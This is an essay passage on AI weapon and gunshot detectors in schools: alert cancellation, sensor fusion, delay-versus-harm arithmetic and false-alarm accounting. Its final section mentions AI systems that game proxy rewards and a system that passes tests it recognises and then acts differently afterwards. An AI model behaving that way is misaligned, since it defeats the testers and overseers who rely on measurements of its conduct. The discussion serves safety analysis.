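At Kenwood, officers received the alert but not its cancellation. In the clarinet case, dispatchers told the officer searching the Florida school that the suspected rifle might be a band instrument, and he then found the boy in the band room, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). He questioned the boy and took no further action. The correction probably helped keep the encounter calm, but a single case is weak evidence.

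Software makes this rule easier to follow. A system that sent an alert to 15 phones, a door controller and a drone has a list of all 17 recipients and can send each a cancellation. Sheridan's lockdown is a harder case because an officer has to walk to the doors.

Someone could cancel a real alert, by mistake or on purpose, so cancelling should require a named person and a reason. It should stop automatic actions without erasing the alert. If a reviewer sees that the detected object is a clarinet, for example, officers already on their way could be told this and continue at normal speed.

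Some machines can't receive a cancellation. A buried mine has no radio, and jamming can block the signal to a drone. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to have, where necessary, a self-destruct or self-neutralization mechanism, which amounts to a cancellation set in advance. Alerts from threat detectors could likewise expire after a few minutes unless someone renews them.

### Require fresh evidence before an irreversible step

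A person who checks an alert by looking at the same image has no new evidence and is under pressure. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Washington Post that a reviewer who hears from a computer that there is a gun, and that seconds count, "is going to err on the side of saying it's a weapon".

Adding a different kind of sensor helps more. Suppose that one in 10,000 loud bangs in a school is a gunshot, and that a microphone detects 95% of gunshots but also reacts to 1% of other bangs. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are gunshots, is about 0.9%. Now add an infrared sensor that detects 90% of muzzle flashes and reacts to 1% of other bangs, independently of the microphone. If an alarm requires both sensors to react, precision rises to about 46%.

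Requiring both sensors to react raises the share of gunshots missed from 5% to 14.5%. The sensors' errors may also not be independent, since a prop gun that flashes can set off both, as one did at the Chicago demonstration. A school could lock its doors when either sensor reacts, but tell police that someone is shooting only when both do.

### When delay costs lives

The best argument against waiting for more evidence is that people may die in the meantime. Justin Marston, who co-founded the company behind the school drones, told Blad that a response has "got to be instantaneous because these things are all over so fast". He is right that shootings end quickly, as the Antioch shooting showed.

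How long a check may take depends on what it delays. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, k the harm that each second of delay causes if it is, r the share of false alarms that the check catches, and C the harm of acting on a false alarm. Ignoring real threats that the check wrongly rejects, it is worth t seconds if:

t < ((1 − p) × r × C) / (p × k)

Suppose that an alarm has a 10% chance of being real, a check catches 90% of false alarms, and each 30 seconds of delay in a real attack leads to one more death. If responding to a false alarm would certainly kill a harmless person, the check may take up to about four minutes. If the response has a one in 1,000 chance of killing someone, as an armed police response might, the check may take only a quarter of a second. Locking a door has an even lower expected harm, so the software should lock it at once.

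The objection therefore holds for lockdowns and, with these numbers, even for sending the police. But k includes only the harm that acting sooner would prevent. If the shooting is usually over before officers arrive, each second of delay in sending them might do a hundredth as much harm, and the check could take up to 24 seconds and still be worthwhile.

Responders can often act quickly and still check the alert. Police can start driving while a reviewer looks at the image, as long as the review can still change what they do when they arrive. Only the use of force has to wait. An order to drop the gun, like the one the school drones give, takes a few seconds, and a boy whose clarinet was mistaken for a gun can put it down.

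Even a quick dispatch has risks, though. Security Journal Americas' *Shooter detection part 1* reports that a weapon went off by accident inside the building during the response to a hoax call about a school shooting. Fresh evidence can also arrive quickly. Lynx Systems (2026), which sells sensors that combine sound and infrared, advertises an alert in under half a second.

Missile defense is the hardest case for the rule, because destroying the wrong object is irreversible and a ship may have only seconds to fire. The crew can gather much of the evidence beforehand by activating the system only where nearly any fast object at close range would be a missile, with an operator who can cancel as a backup. The same argument would not justify a weapon that fires automatically in a school hallway, where nearly everyone who resembles a gunman is a student.

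### Record what happened, including nothing

Vendors and police departments tend to report successes. SoundThinking reports that alerts in Pueblo led responders to 37 victims in two years, or about one victim for every 91 of the 3,383 alerts. Finding those victims is a real benefit, but the company's page doesn't give the number of unfounded alerts. The Washington Post reports ZeroEyes's figure of more than 1,000 weapons detected in three years, also without a count of false alerts.

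New York's police describe their *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations Report* as a count of drone uses by reason and borough. If the report also included what each drone found, outsiders could compare alerts with 911 calls. Omaha logs each drone's flight path and camera activity, which helps with complaints but doesn't by itself record whether the alert was right.

Keeping records of harmless cases intrudes on privacy, since most of them concern people who did nothing wrong. A city can reduce the intrusion by keeping the outcome, time and place of each alert and deleting the video. Records of alerts also leave out the threats that a detector missed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested for misses by having people attack the system and counting the serious weaknesses they found per thousand queries. It also measured refusals, and hardly any seller of threat detectors has done both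 in public. Independent testers should repeat both measurements, because the developers had an interest in the results.

### Count false alarms in the operator's score

Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, said that school and police officials want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt". They may well want that, but much of the harm from false alarms falls on the students whom armed officers confront. If a company loses customers when it misses a gun but hardly any when it mistakes a clarinet for one, it has the same incentive as under New York's formula, even without a written score.

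A better score would penalize the operator for both misses and false alarms, weighted by the harm each does. A classifier that blocked every chemistry question would have no misses, but its false alarms would give it a very high total penalty.

Operators can manipulate this score as well. A company could hold back doubtful alerts, knowing that police rarely learn about the shootings it missed. If police decide which alerts count as false, they could use that decision to cut their bill. An independent tester should check the system at unannounced times with both real threats and harmless imitations, such as blank shots and firecrackers for a gunshot detector. This would make it harder, though not impossible, to improve the score without improving the detector.

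### Where the comparison breaks down

Threat detectors are simple compared with many AI systems. They don't plan or seek a high score, and they don't learn from their alerts in the field, although companies retrain them and ShotSpotter's software takes recent nearby incidents into account. A weapon scanner's errors come from coincidence, such as a binder happening to resemble a gun.

Training an AI system to score well on a proxy is different because the training searches for whatever raises the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models that developers optimize against a learned measure of answer quality. In its example, good answers tend to be long, so a model can learn to write longer answers that are no better. Suppose a proxy wrongly approves one bad output in 100,000. A person who tries ten outputs will almost certainly not find one of these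 errors, but a search through a million will find about ten and may select them. The record of scanners and microphones therefore probably understates how badly a proxy can fail under optimization.

That paper described its models as too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. AI systems have become far more capable since it appeared in 2022. Planted tests give a fair estimate of how often a weapon scanner misses guns, because the scanner reacts the same way to a police officer carrying one during a test as to a student carrying one on a school day. Testing AI systems is a particular concern because a system that could recognize a test might pass it and act differently afterward.

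Safety classifiers and target profiles are more like the detectors, since most of them apply a fixed rule to a measurement. But a classifier faces many more deliberate attacks than a school scanner, and an enemy has strong reasons to disguise a truck. The comparison with weapons would weaken further if the weapons kept learning in the field, because an error rate measured before a weapon went into use might no longer apply by the time it fired. The ICRC warns about machine learning that lets a weapon change how it functions after activation, and wants to ban weapons whose users can't sufficiently predict their effects.
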